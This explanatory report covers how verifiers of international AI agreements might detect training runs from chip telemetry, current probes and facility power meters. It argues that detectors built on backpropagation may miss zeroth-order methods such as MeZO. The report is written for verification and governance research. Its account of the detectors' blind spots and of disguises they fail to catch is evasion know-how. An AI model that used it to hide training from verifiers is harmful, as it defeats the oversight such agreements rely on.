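# Detecting AI Training That Uses Unfamiliar Algorithms

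## Why a verifier needs to recognise training, and what a detector learns from

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs improve. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. Several proposed international agreements on AI would limit training but allow inference. The operator is the organisation that runs the computers, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to the agreement. Such an agreement can only work if the verifier can tell training from inference.

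An operator may not want to show its code, and a verifier may not believe the code it sees. Physical measurements avoid some of these problems, because the power that chips draw, the heat they give off and the data they send one another depend on the job they are running. A workload classifier is a program that uses such measurements to label a job as training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Existing classifiers learned to recognise training from jobs that use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change a model's weights. Other methods exist, and these classifiers may not recognise training that uses them.

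### Why limit training and leave inference alone

States may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot see that their rivals are doing the same, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats verification as a condition for any serious agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts one, to be led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A model that existed before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP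 to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that developers were already carrying out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and those that set a strict limit place it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Scher draft does not stop member states from running models that already exist. This is partly because developers have released the weights of many strong models for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies, though it can stop people from training them much further. Letting countries keep their chips and AI services also gives them a reason to join. Finally, Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is making a new AI than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research towards a more powerful successor.

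That last argument depends on a judgement that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of such research. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, an agreement would have to control inference as well. The case for leaving inference uncontrolled is therefore weaker if more capable models are already in use when the agreement is signed.

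People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much training to allow. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models, which suits a complete pause on training. Training verification would allow some training and check that it follows rules such as a FLOP cap. Lui thinks this is arguably harder technically. AI 2040, a policy plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts inference-only verification first, but Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it. A classifier could be used in either approach, to look for any training under a pause or undeclared training under a cap.

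*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Those tools might not need to include sensors and classifiers. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the companies, with broad physical access and sight of internal messages and work logs, and no new technology would be necessary. If governments accepted such intrusive inspection, classifiers would play only a supporting role. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes instead that states will want to protect very sensitive uses of AI. It concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing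 today, but that a few years of serious work could change that.

If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, the Scher draft would require the operator to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the measure that always works. They value reliable checks on chip activity because these let permitted work continue, which makes an agreement cheaper and easier to support. A good classifier could therefore allow services such as chatbots to keep running.

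### What a chip does in one training step

A verifier cannot tell whether a chip is being used for training by looking at the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, to train seventeen language models, run the same seventeen, and do twenty-five jobs unrelated to AI. These workloads differ in their sequence of operations.

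Ordinary training repeats a short cycle, called the training step, many times. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w starts at 2 and the input is 3, the model returns 6. Running the model on an input to get an output is called the forward pass. If the right answer is 12 and the error is the square of the gap between the output and the right answer, the error is 36.

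The backward pass then computes how the error would change if the weight moved slightly. This slope, called the gradient, is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36 here. The minus sign means that raising w slightly would lower the error. In a real model the gradient has one entry for every weight, and backpropagation computes all of them in a single sweep from the output back to the input.

Last comes the optimizer update, which moves the weights a little way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2 − 0.01 × (−36) = 2.36. Feed in 3 again and the model returns 7.08, so the error has fallen from 36 to about 24. In general the rule is

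w_new = w − η × g

where g is the gradient and η the step size. The optimizers in common use also keep running averages of past gradients, so the update has to read and rewrite several numbers for each weight. It does very little arithmetic and moves a great deal of memory.

The backward pass takes most of the compute in a training step. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts it at about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, because each layer needs one large multiplication going forward and two going back. Going forward, the chip multiplies a table of inputs X by a table of weights W. Going backward, it receives an error signal from the layer above and does two multiplications of the same size. It multiplies the signal by X to get the gradient for W, and by W to get the error signal for the layer below. A whole step therefore takes about three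 times as much compute as a forward pass alone.

The ratio also lets us convert the treaty's compute limits into amounts of training text. Each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward pass, so a full training step takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights would then use about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and reach the 10²⁴ limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

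No single chip can do that much computation in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, an earlier model of Nvidia data-centre chip, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large runs are therefore spread over thousands of chips, which adds another stage to the training step. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own slice of the data. After the backward pass, each group has a different gradient, and the groups must average these gradients before updating their weights, or the copies would diverge. For the 70-billion-weight model, at two bytes per number, each group has 140 gigabytes of gradient to share at every step.

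Inference has none of this traffic. A chatbot runs a forward pass over the user's prompt and then one more for each token of its reply. It runs no backward pass or optimizer update, so the weights don't change. A reply of a thousand words takes up a few kilobytes.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) bases a proposal on that gap. A group of 128 chips would have fast links among themselves and a link to the outside with enough bandwidth for tokens but far too little for gradients. The group could still serve a text model but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this more promising than classifying jobs from power readings, which they expected to be difficult against a determined state. The proposal depends on how training works, though, and when Scher and colleagues repeat the bandwidth argument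 in their treaty commentary, they qualify it as holding for the algorithms of 2025.

### Building a classifier from labelled jobs

To train a classifier of this kind, the verifier runs jobs whose nature it knows, records the signals, and labels each recording. These labelled jobs are the reference set. A program then reduces each recording to a few dozen summary numbers, such as how strongly the current fluctuates at various frequencies, and a learning algorithm searches for combinations of those numbers that separate the labels. Gargiulo and Kulp, and also Rahman and Tajdari, settled on a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, with the final label decided by majority vote. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes this as the default approach in the field, in which a classifier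 learns from labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work on the verifier's own chips and is then applied to the operator's.

Gargiulo and Kulp's reference set holds 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. Rahman and Tajdari collected telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, from 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, ranging from cryptocurrency mining to video rendering. In nearly half of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

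Suppose a verifier records three jobs: a chatbot answering questions, a language model being trained by backpropagation, and a simulation of air flowing over a wing. The classifier learns to tell them apart perfectly. If the operator only ever runs those three kinds of job, the verifier is in a closed world, where every job it meets is similar to one in the reference set, and the perfect score is a good guide to how the classifier will perform on new jobs.

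Now the operator runs a weather forecast. The classifier must choose one of its three labels, because it has no "none of these" option. It may label the forecast an air-flow simulation, which is close enough, or training, which would send an inspector on a wasted trip. This is an open-world setting, meaning that the detector meets kinds of job missing from its reference set. A confidence score doesn't solve the problem, because it only measures how the votes split among the known labels. A score of 95 per cent for inference means that the job looks more like the chatbot than like the other two known kinds of job, and that can be true of a job that is none of the three.

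It is worse for a classifier to mistake unfamiliar training for inference than to mistake unfamiliar permitted work for training. A false alarm leads the verifier to investigate and discover the error, but a missed training run continues because nobody investigates.

### What the label covers and what the examples cover

The Scher draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which includes methods not yet invented. The reference sets are narrower. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings cover three methods, all of which run a backward pass: full fine-tuning, which changes every weight of an existing model; LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small added set of weights; and gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several batches of data before each update.

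The definition of the "training" label can assume a particular training method. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a five-second window of signal as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. This rule is sensible for ordinary training of a modest model on one chip, because steps come quickly. But if a method spent ten minutes testing a model between updates, that testing would fill 120 windows, and at most one of them would count as training, even though the run as a whole was improving the weights.

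The extra arithmetic of the backward pass, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a fundamental physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, constrains only those who run a backward pass. Researchers can also improve a model by nudging its weights, comparing the outputs and keeping the changes that helped, as zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies do. A classifier whose only examples of training used backpropagation learns the physical signs of backpropagation. It has had no occasion to separate those signs from weight improvement, because the two occurred together in every training job it was shown.

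*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists a version of this problem as unsolved, noting that any technique for classifying workloads must keep up as chips, software and algorithms change over the years. Changes in hardware and software are probably easier to handle, because the verifier can get the new chip or library version, rerun the old reference jobs and refit the classifier. A new training algorithm may exist only inside the operator's laboratory, in which case the verifier has no examples of it to record.

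An agreement would also give people a reason to look for unfamiliar training algorithms. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban aimed solely at machine learning would push researchers towards methods outside its definitions, so they made their own definitions broad. A detector that recognised only one family of methods would create the same incentive to use others. Scher and colleagues also propose a whitelist under which training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would read the code before giving permission. This covers declared runs, but an operator hiding a run would not submit its code, so the verifier would have only the power readings.

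## What present detectors recognise in a training run

Engineers were identifying jobs from power draw before anyone proposed using it to police AI training. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues used an external power meter to identify which of a set of known scientific programs a server was running. They hoped this would help schedule jobs around the available electricity. They scored 98 per cent on one version of their benchmark programs and 85 per cent on another. Every program in the test also appeared among the labelled examples, so these scores don't show how well the method would handle unfamiliar programs.

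Three groups applied the same idea to AI training in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari read counters inside the chip, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that power it, and a third group designed a detector for the electricity meter of a whole data centre. The detectors measure in different places, so they pick up different parts of the training step.

### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, a software library from Nvidia, to read nine values once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. None of these values reveals the model's weights or the training data. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job, whereas Rahman and Tajdari say the profiling tool used by an earlier system, WAVE, adds 1,200 to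 5,300 per cent to the running time.

Their program cuts each recording into windows, usually of thirty seconds, and reduces each window to 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are simple statistics such as the average, spread and extremes of each reading. Another fifteen measure autocorrelation, or how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. For example, if a chip's power rises and falls every ten seconds, the autocorrelation at a ten-second delay will be high. Most of the rest describe how memory use climbs at the start of a job and then levels off, whether the power repeats in cycles, and how often the chip goes idle.

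Two random forests then work in sequence. The first uses all the features to separate AI jobs from everything else. The second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the features that record absolute levels, such as average power or peak memory, from the second forest so that it would not memorise how much power particular models draw on particular chips. It therefore relies mostly on the shape and rhythm of the signals. A simpler classifier, which adds up the features with a weight for each, reached 89.8 per cent accuracy where the forest reached 98.2, so the signs of training lie partly in combinations of readings.

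The 98.2 per cent is the share of windows labelled correctly across 1,396 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. It isn't quite a score for ordinary work, because that many runs must include most of the disguised ones, and the classifier had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise. A better guide is a test in which Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time, built the classifier from the others, and scored it on the one it lacked. It averaged 97.6 per cent. (Against some disguises missing from its reference set, it caught only 43 per cent of the training.)

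In the main test the classifier flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the non-training windows. Each window lasts thirty seconds, so a day contains 2,880 of them, and a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 90 false alarms a day if the verifier acted on every flagged window. In practice the errors would probably cluster in a few kinds of job. The verifier could raise the threshold or wait for several flagged windows in a row, but would then miss more of the training or catch it later.

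The classifier also worked well on new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari built it from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It scored 100 per cent on eight of the nine and above 99 per cent on the other. This worked only because the examples came from varied hardware. Classifiers built from one consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Although the chip was new in each test, the jobs mostly were not, since many of the same workloads had run on the other eight models.

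Some tests used servers with up to eight chips training one model together. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the classifier learned to recognise the exchange of data between chips after each forward and backward pass. The nine readings don't include traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips, so the classifier must have detected the exchange through its effect on another reading, such as power.

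All of this depends on accurate readings. The verifier receives the counter readings through software on the operator's machine, so the operator could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chips will one day have hardware to protect and sign the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem by measuring from outside.

### The current into the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the current inside. They sampled the current into one H200 chip ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. The probe responds only to changes in the current, so it can't show how much power the chip uses overall. None of their thirty features depends on the signal's strength. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations divide between low and high frequencies, and eight describe the pattern over time, such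 as how often the chip switches between active and quiet.

They also use two forests in sequence. They divided the seventeen language models into five groups, built the classifier from four groups and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy on these unseen models was 97 per cent. Labelling every recording as training would have given 55 per cent accuracy, so they also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three classes equal weight. It was 0.955.

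Most of the useful information was at low frequencies. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 samples, accuracy was still 94.6 per cent, so a verifier might manage with much cheaper equipment than theirs.

The clearest mark of training was the optimizer update. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does large multiplications and its current fluctuates strongly. The update is mostly memory traffic, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it. With 8 billion weights and an optimizer that keeps two running averages per weight, the chip reads four numbers for each weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes back three. At two bytes per number, that is 112 gigabytes, which takes about 55 milliseconds at two terabytes per second. During that time the current fluctuates much less, and the remaining fluctuation shifts towards low frequencies.

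Gargiulo and Kulp turned this dip into a rule of its own. They track the strength of the fluctuations and calculate

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

If the strength is normally 100 and falls to 32 during an update, the depth is 0.68. During the forward and backward passes, the depth is near zero. The rule flags a recording as training if the depth passes a threshold, set between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the version of the classifier, and if more than half of the power in the dip lies below 10 kilohertz. The second condition is meant to exclude pauses, when the chip also goes quiet but the remaining power is mostly high-frequency noise. The rule is useful when the update takes up only about 1 per cent of a recording, because the forests use averages over the whole five seconds, which such a short event barely changes.

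This detector looks for something closer to the change in the weights than the other two do. But it recognises the memory traffic of one kind of update, in which the chip rewrites many weights and running averages in a single burst. With LoRA the burst is much shorter because few weights change.

The inference recordings also make the test more controlled than real conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded forward passes over 512-token texts, in the same batch sizes as training, so training differs from inference only by adding the backward pass and the update. These forward passes resemble prefill, the stage in which a chatbot processes a prompt. The recordings don't include decoding, the stage in which it generates its answer one token at a time, which is much of the work in a data centre that runs chatbots.

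Kimpson later tested the published forests on new recordings from the same model of chip, with a much smaller language model and a slower sampling rate. The forest built only from undisguised work wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of prefill windows as training. A second version, for which Gargiulo and Kulp had added examples of disguised training, flagged all of them. Prefill is ordinary permitted work, and a verifier could not have predicted either result by examining the forests. Some of the difference may come from the equipment, but a verifier would face differences in equipment too.

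### The rhythm of a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be laborious, and operators may object. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask what a verifier could learn from a single power meter for a rack or a building. Such a meter can't pick out the optimizer update on any one chip, but it can still pick up the rhythm of the whole run.

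In large training runs, the chips usually compute their gradients at the same time, then all wait while they exchange them. Power use across the whole cluster is high during the computation and drops during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the electricity supply from these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports measurements from eight servers training a 70-billion-weight model, in which power followed a square wave with regular drops on all eight.

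Facility-scale recordings are mostly proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated ones. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Ko and Zhu note that grid monitors have linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second, and each cycle in the model lasts roughly that long. The computing phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of the cycle, and power falls by about 30 per cent while the chips synchronise. The drop in *EasyRider* is much larger, so the simulation may understate how visible training is.

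The rhythm of a training run wanders, so a detector can't simply look for a peak at one frequency. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run, sometimes for hours. Kimpson and colleagues tried a conventional test for a fixed frequency. It caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, 59 per cent when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 cycles a second, and 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4.

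Their own detector follows the rhythm as it moves. It takes five minutes of meter readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it measures the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each with the median for that frame. The comparison uses logarithms, so a contrast of 0 means that a frequency is typical and 2 means that it is about seven times as strong as usual. An algorithm called Viterbi then finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

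score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

Suppose a line of contrast 2 appears in all three frames of a recording and moves to the neighbouring frequency once. Its score is (6 − 1) / 3, or about 1.7. The detector reports training when the score exceeds about 0.91, a threshold Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1 per cent of simulated facilities without a large training run would exceed it. Inference also fluctuates, but users' requests start and finish at irregular times, so no single frequency stays strong for long. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

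This method detected every undisguised run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 per cent of them when it wandered by the largest amount tested. Each figure comes from 200 simulated recordings. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, but accumulating evidence over a longer period brings the rate down to around 0.1 per cent per day-long run.

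The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, because each reading came at nearly the same point in the cycle. Rahman and Tajdari's counters also report once a second, so their classifier can detect slow rhythms directly but would get at best a distorted version of this one.

The main weakness of these results is the simulated inference. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they designed the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. If real data centres have stronger rhythms than the simulation when serving users, the detector will raise more false alarms. Their band of frequencies may also be too narrow. *EasyRider* describes power drops every few seconds, and a cycle longer than about 3.3 seconds would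 fall below the band. The verifier could extend the band downwards, but this would require longer frames.

Kimpson and colleagues state that they detect a periodic schedule, not training itself. They tested three classifiers on five simulated loads that train nothing: a job that goes through every stage of training but discards the update, a job that only calculates gradients, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a chip's power controller switching back and forth, and a stream of inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Two of the classifiers combined the tracker's score with other features, and the third was a random forest that used the shape of the power signal. All three labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each load as training. Two of the three also missed about half of the recordings of simulated training with a drifting, irregular schedule.

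The rhythm also depends on having many chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100, an older data-centre chip, the training cycle changed power draw by about 0.4 per cent, because one chip has no others to wait for. The facility detector therefore recognises large groups of chips that repeatedly stop to exchange data.

### Does training always use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics limits how well anyone can hide training. A training step takes about three times the computation of a forward pass, so they reason that training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as running the model on them. An operator can spread this energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important as operators learn to defeat the others.

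The argument concerns energy per token, which none of the detectors measures. A chip can run near full power in both training and inference. Training then processes tokens more slowly, which a power meter doesn't record. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a study of Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training. That difference reflects how operators use their chips, and it could change if they packed inference work more tightly.

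To use the threefold ratio, a verifier would have to know how many tokens the operator had processed and how much energy each should take. Both are hard to establish, because energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and where the data is stored. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone give only a weak upper bound on hidden computation.

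The ratio also assumes that training and inference process their tokens in the same way. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates energy use from the individual operations inside a chip and checks the method against measurements on A100s. It uses about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and about 105 for fetching a byte from main memory, so fetching one byte takes about as much energy as 150 operations. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, a chatbot answering one user has to fetch all 16 gigabytes for every token it writes, which takes about 1.7 joules. The arithmetic for training on one token, at six operations per weight, takes about 0.03 joules.

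Training also uses energy in other ways, including its own memory traffic, but it spreads each fetch of the weights over thousands of tokens. A chatbot that answers many users at once can share each fetch among them, so the gap shrinks as the service gets busier. The threefold ratio is a fair comparison between training on a text and reading the same text in equally large batches. Writing a token with a lightly used chatbot can easily take more energy than training on one.

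Finally, the argument applies only to operators who run a backward pass. Most of the extra energy in training goes into that pass, and the weight update itself uses little. Rahman and Tajdari say that training can match the energy of inference only by skipping the update, in which case the model would learn nothing. But an operator who could find a useful update without a backward pass would use about as much energy per token as in inference. The operator might have to process many more tokens to make the same progress, but the extra energy would go into more forward passes, and the run would look to a verifier like a busy inference service.

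### Operations per byte

Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether a verifier could replace all these features with a single physical measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Writing a chatbot's answer for one user has a very low intensity, one operation per byte, because the chip fetches each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If the chip instead reads eight prompts of 512 tokens together, it can use each weight 4,096 times per fetch, and the intensity can rise into the thousands. Training does the same large multiplications in similar batches, so it also has a high intensity.

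Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training jobs on an H100 and compared them with the range that training occupies. Of these, 101 (35.3 per cent) fell inside the training range, but they had chosen difficult cases, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often the problem would arise in an ordinary data centre. Prompt reading with the GPT-2 family of language models, which made up 115 of the configurations, matched training almost exactly. Image recognition entered the range as the batches grew. Writing answers stayed limited by memory speed. They concluded that intensity alone can't separate training from inference and that a classifier needs to track how the signals change over time.

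Nine of the 286 jobs were what they call forward-only execution. They took the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, and removed the backward pass and the optimizer update. They describe this as the closest neighbour to training and count it as non-training, which is correct for these nine jobs because the weights never changed. But a training method that used only forward passes could do nearly the same arithmetic and move nearly the same data, and it should be classified as training. The sweep didn't include such a method, so it can't show whether their classifier would tell the two apart.

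### Which training methods the detectors have met

Rahman and Tajdari's reference set is the most varied. It includes ordinary training on one chip, data-parallel training, in which each chip holds a full copy of the model, and fully sharded training, in which each chip holds only part of the weights and gradients, leaving room for larger models. Their 421 disguised runs change the timing of training, its memory use or the other work running beside it, but none of the twenty families of disguise replaces backpropagation.

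Kimpson and colleagues designed the facility detector around one description of training, in which chips compute gradients and then exchange them in lockstep, and used simulated recordings to set its threshold. It therefore has no reference set in the usual sense. Kimpson's later study on a single H200 is mainly about a detector that learns only from permitted work, but it includes a classifier built from labelled training for comparison. The table shows the methods in each set. "Simulated" means the group modelled a method's power draw without running it.

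| Training method | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues | Kimpson (comparison classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or fine-tuning of all weights | 180 runs | 170 recordings | Simulated | Yes |
| LoRA | 42 runs | 170 recordings | None | Yes |
| Gradient accumulation | Disguised runs only | 170 recordings | Simulated disguises only | None |
| Data-parallel training | 72 runs | None | Simulated | None |
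| Fully sharded training | 152 runs | None | None | None |
| Zeroth-order methods | None | None | None | None |
| Evolution strategies | None | None | None | None |
| Forward-only learning rules | None | None | None | None |

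## Zeroth-order fine-tuning

Zeroth-order methods train a model by comparing its results under slightly different weights, without a backward pass. None of the detectors' reference sets includes such a method. Since 2023, researchers have applied zeroth-order methods to large language models, mostly for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task. Pretraining a model from random weights on a large body of text has proved much harder with these methods.

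### Two forward passes instead of a backward pass

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Someone who can only run the model forwards can still estimate the gradient by changing one weight slightly, measuring the loss again, and repeating this for every other weight. This takes at least one forward pass per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would need at least 13 billion passes before its first update.

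The two-point estimator, which James Spall published in 1992, moves all the weights at once. Let θ be the list of d weights and L(θ) the loss. Draw a list z of d random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and choose a small number ε. Run the model once with weights θ + εz and once with weights θ − εz, on the same examples. The estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z

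The fraction is the slope of the loss in the direction z. The update moves the weights along z if the slope is negative, because that lowers the loss, and the opposite way if it is positive.

This gives the right gradient on average. For small ε, the slope equals z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_d g_d, where g is the exact gradient. The estimate for the first weight is the slope times z₁, which is z₁²g₁ + z₁z₂g₂ + …. The average of z₁² is 1, and the average of z₁z₂ is 0 because the two numbers are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The estimate therefore averages to g₁, and the same holds for every other weight.

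Suppose the toy model from the first section has a second weight. The weights are 2 and 1, the inputs are 3 and 1, and the model returns 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The right answer is still 12, so the loss is 25 and the exact gradient is (−30, −10). For simplicity, let each random number be +1 or −1, and let ε be 0.01. If z is (1, −1), the two trial models return 7.02 and 6.98, with losses of 24.8004 and 25.2004. The difference of −0.4, divided by 0.02, gives a slope of −20, so the estimate is (−20, 20). If z is (1, 1), the estimate is (−40, −40). The other two possible draws are the negatives of these and give the same estimates. The average of the estimates is (−30, −10), which is the exact gradient.

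The first estimate has the wrong sign for the second weight. Even so, a step size of 0.01 changes the weights to 2.2 and 0.8 and lowers the loss from 25 to about 21. The exact gradient would have lowered it to 16.

### The cost of having many weights

The estimates in this example are inaccurate and, on average, too large. The squared length of the exact gradient is 30² + 10² = 1,000. The squared lengths of the two estimates are 800 and 3,200, which average 2,000, twice the exact value for this model with two weights.

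With random numbers from a bell curve, the factor is d + 2. The estimate is the slope times z, so its squared length is the slope squared times (z₁² + … + z_d²). A bell curve has no preferred direction, so we can choose axes that make the gradient point along the first one. The slope is then |g|z₁, and the average squared length is

|g|² × average of (z₁⁴ + z₁²z₂² + … + z₁²z_d²) = |g|² × (3 + (d − 1)) = (d + 2)|g|²

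because z₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 terms averages 1. For 13 billion weights, the estimate is typically about 114,000 times as long as the gradient, and almost all of that length is noise. Averaging over n random directions reduces the factor to 1 + (d + 1)/n, the expression that appears in the step-size limits of Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?* This helps little unless n is comparable to d.

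A noisy estimate forces the operator to take small steps. If ℓ is the sharpest curvature of the loss, a step of size η changes the loss on average by at most

−η|g|² + ½η²ℓ × (average squared length of the estimate)

The first term is the progress and the second is the risk of overshooting. With the exact gradient, the best step size is 1/ℓ, which lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2ℓ). With the two-point estimator, the second term is d + 2 times as large, so the best step size and the guaranteed progress are both d + 2 times smaller. If 625 steps of backpropagation were enough to fine-tune a model with 13 billion weights, the two-point estimator might need 8 trillion. This is why people expected the estimator to be useless for large models.

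### MeZO

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that 20,000 steps were enough for zeroth-order fine-tuning of OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. Its method, MeZO, is the two-point estimator modified to use less memory.

A plain implementation has to store the random perturbation z, which is as large as the model. MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates z from it when needed. At each step, the program adds εz to the weights and measures the loss, subtracts 2εz and measures the loss again, then adds εz to restore the original weights. It then regenerates z and applies the update. All of these changes to the weights are made in the memory that already holds the model.

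Fine-tuning with backpropagation needs much more memory than zeroth-order fine-tuning because it keeps each layer's outputs from the forward pass for the backward pass, and also stores gradients and running averages. Malladi and colleagues measured a twelvefold difference for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion weights. On one A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, they could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, a zeroth-order method, but only one with 2.7 billion using Adam, a standard optimizer that uses backpropagation.

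Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on eleven language tasks with 1,000 examples each. On seven tasks, the best of three versions of MeZO came within one percentage point of backpropagation or beat it. On the worst of the other four, it fell 14 points short. Two of the seven successes are weaker evidence for MeZO, because on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and ReCoRD, a reading test, backpropagation left the model less accurate than it had been without fine-tuning. They also applied MeZO to a model with 66 billion weights, where it did better than the untuned model on five of six tasks.

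MeZO took 32 times as many steps as backpropagation, but for a model with 30 billion weights, each step ran 7.7 times as fast on an eighth as many chips. The whole job therefore took about half the GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues caution that this depends on the implementation.

### Why fine-tuning works at all

The pessimistic calculation assumes that the loss curves as sharply in every direction as it does in the sharpest one. If the loss is flat in most directions, most of the noise is harmless, because moving the weights along a flat direction doesn't change the loss.

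Malladi and colleagues express this through the effective rank r, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If a model has a billion weights but the loss curves equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest, r is 100. Using the actual curvatures in the earlier calculation replaces the factor d + 2 with at most r + 2. The number of steps then depends on how complicated the task is for the model, not on the number of weights.

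Malladi and colleagues could not measure r for a large model because it takes too much computation, so their evidence is indirect. Earlier researchers had found that the loss of a trained network curves sharply in only a few directions, and that fine-tuning can succeed while changing fewer than 200 independent quantities. Malladi and colleagues also compared MeZO on all the weights with MeZO on a small added set, as in LoRA. The two converged at similar rates, although the second should have been enormously faster if the number of weights set the speed.

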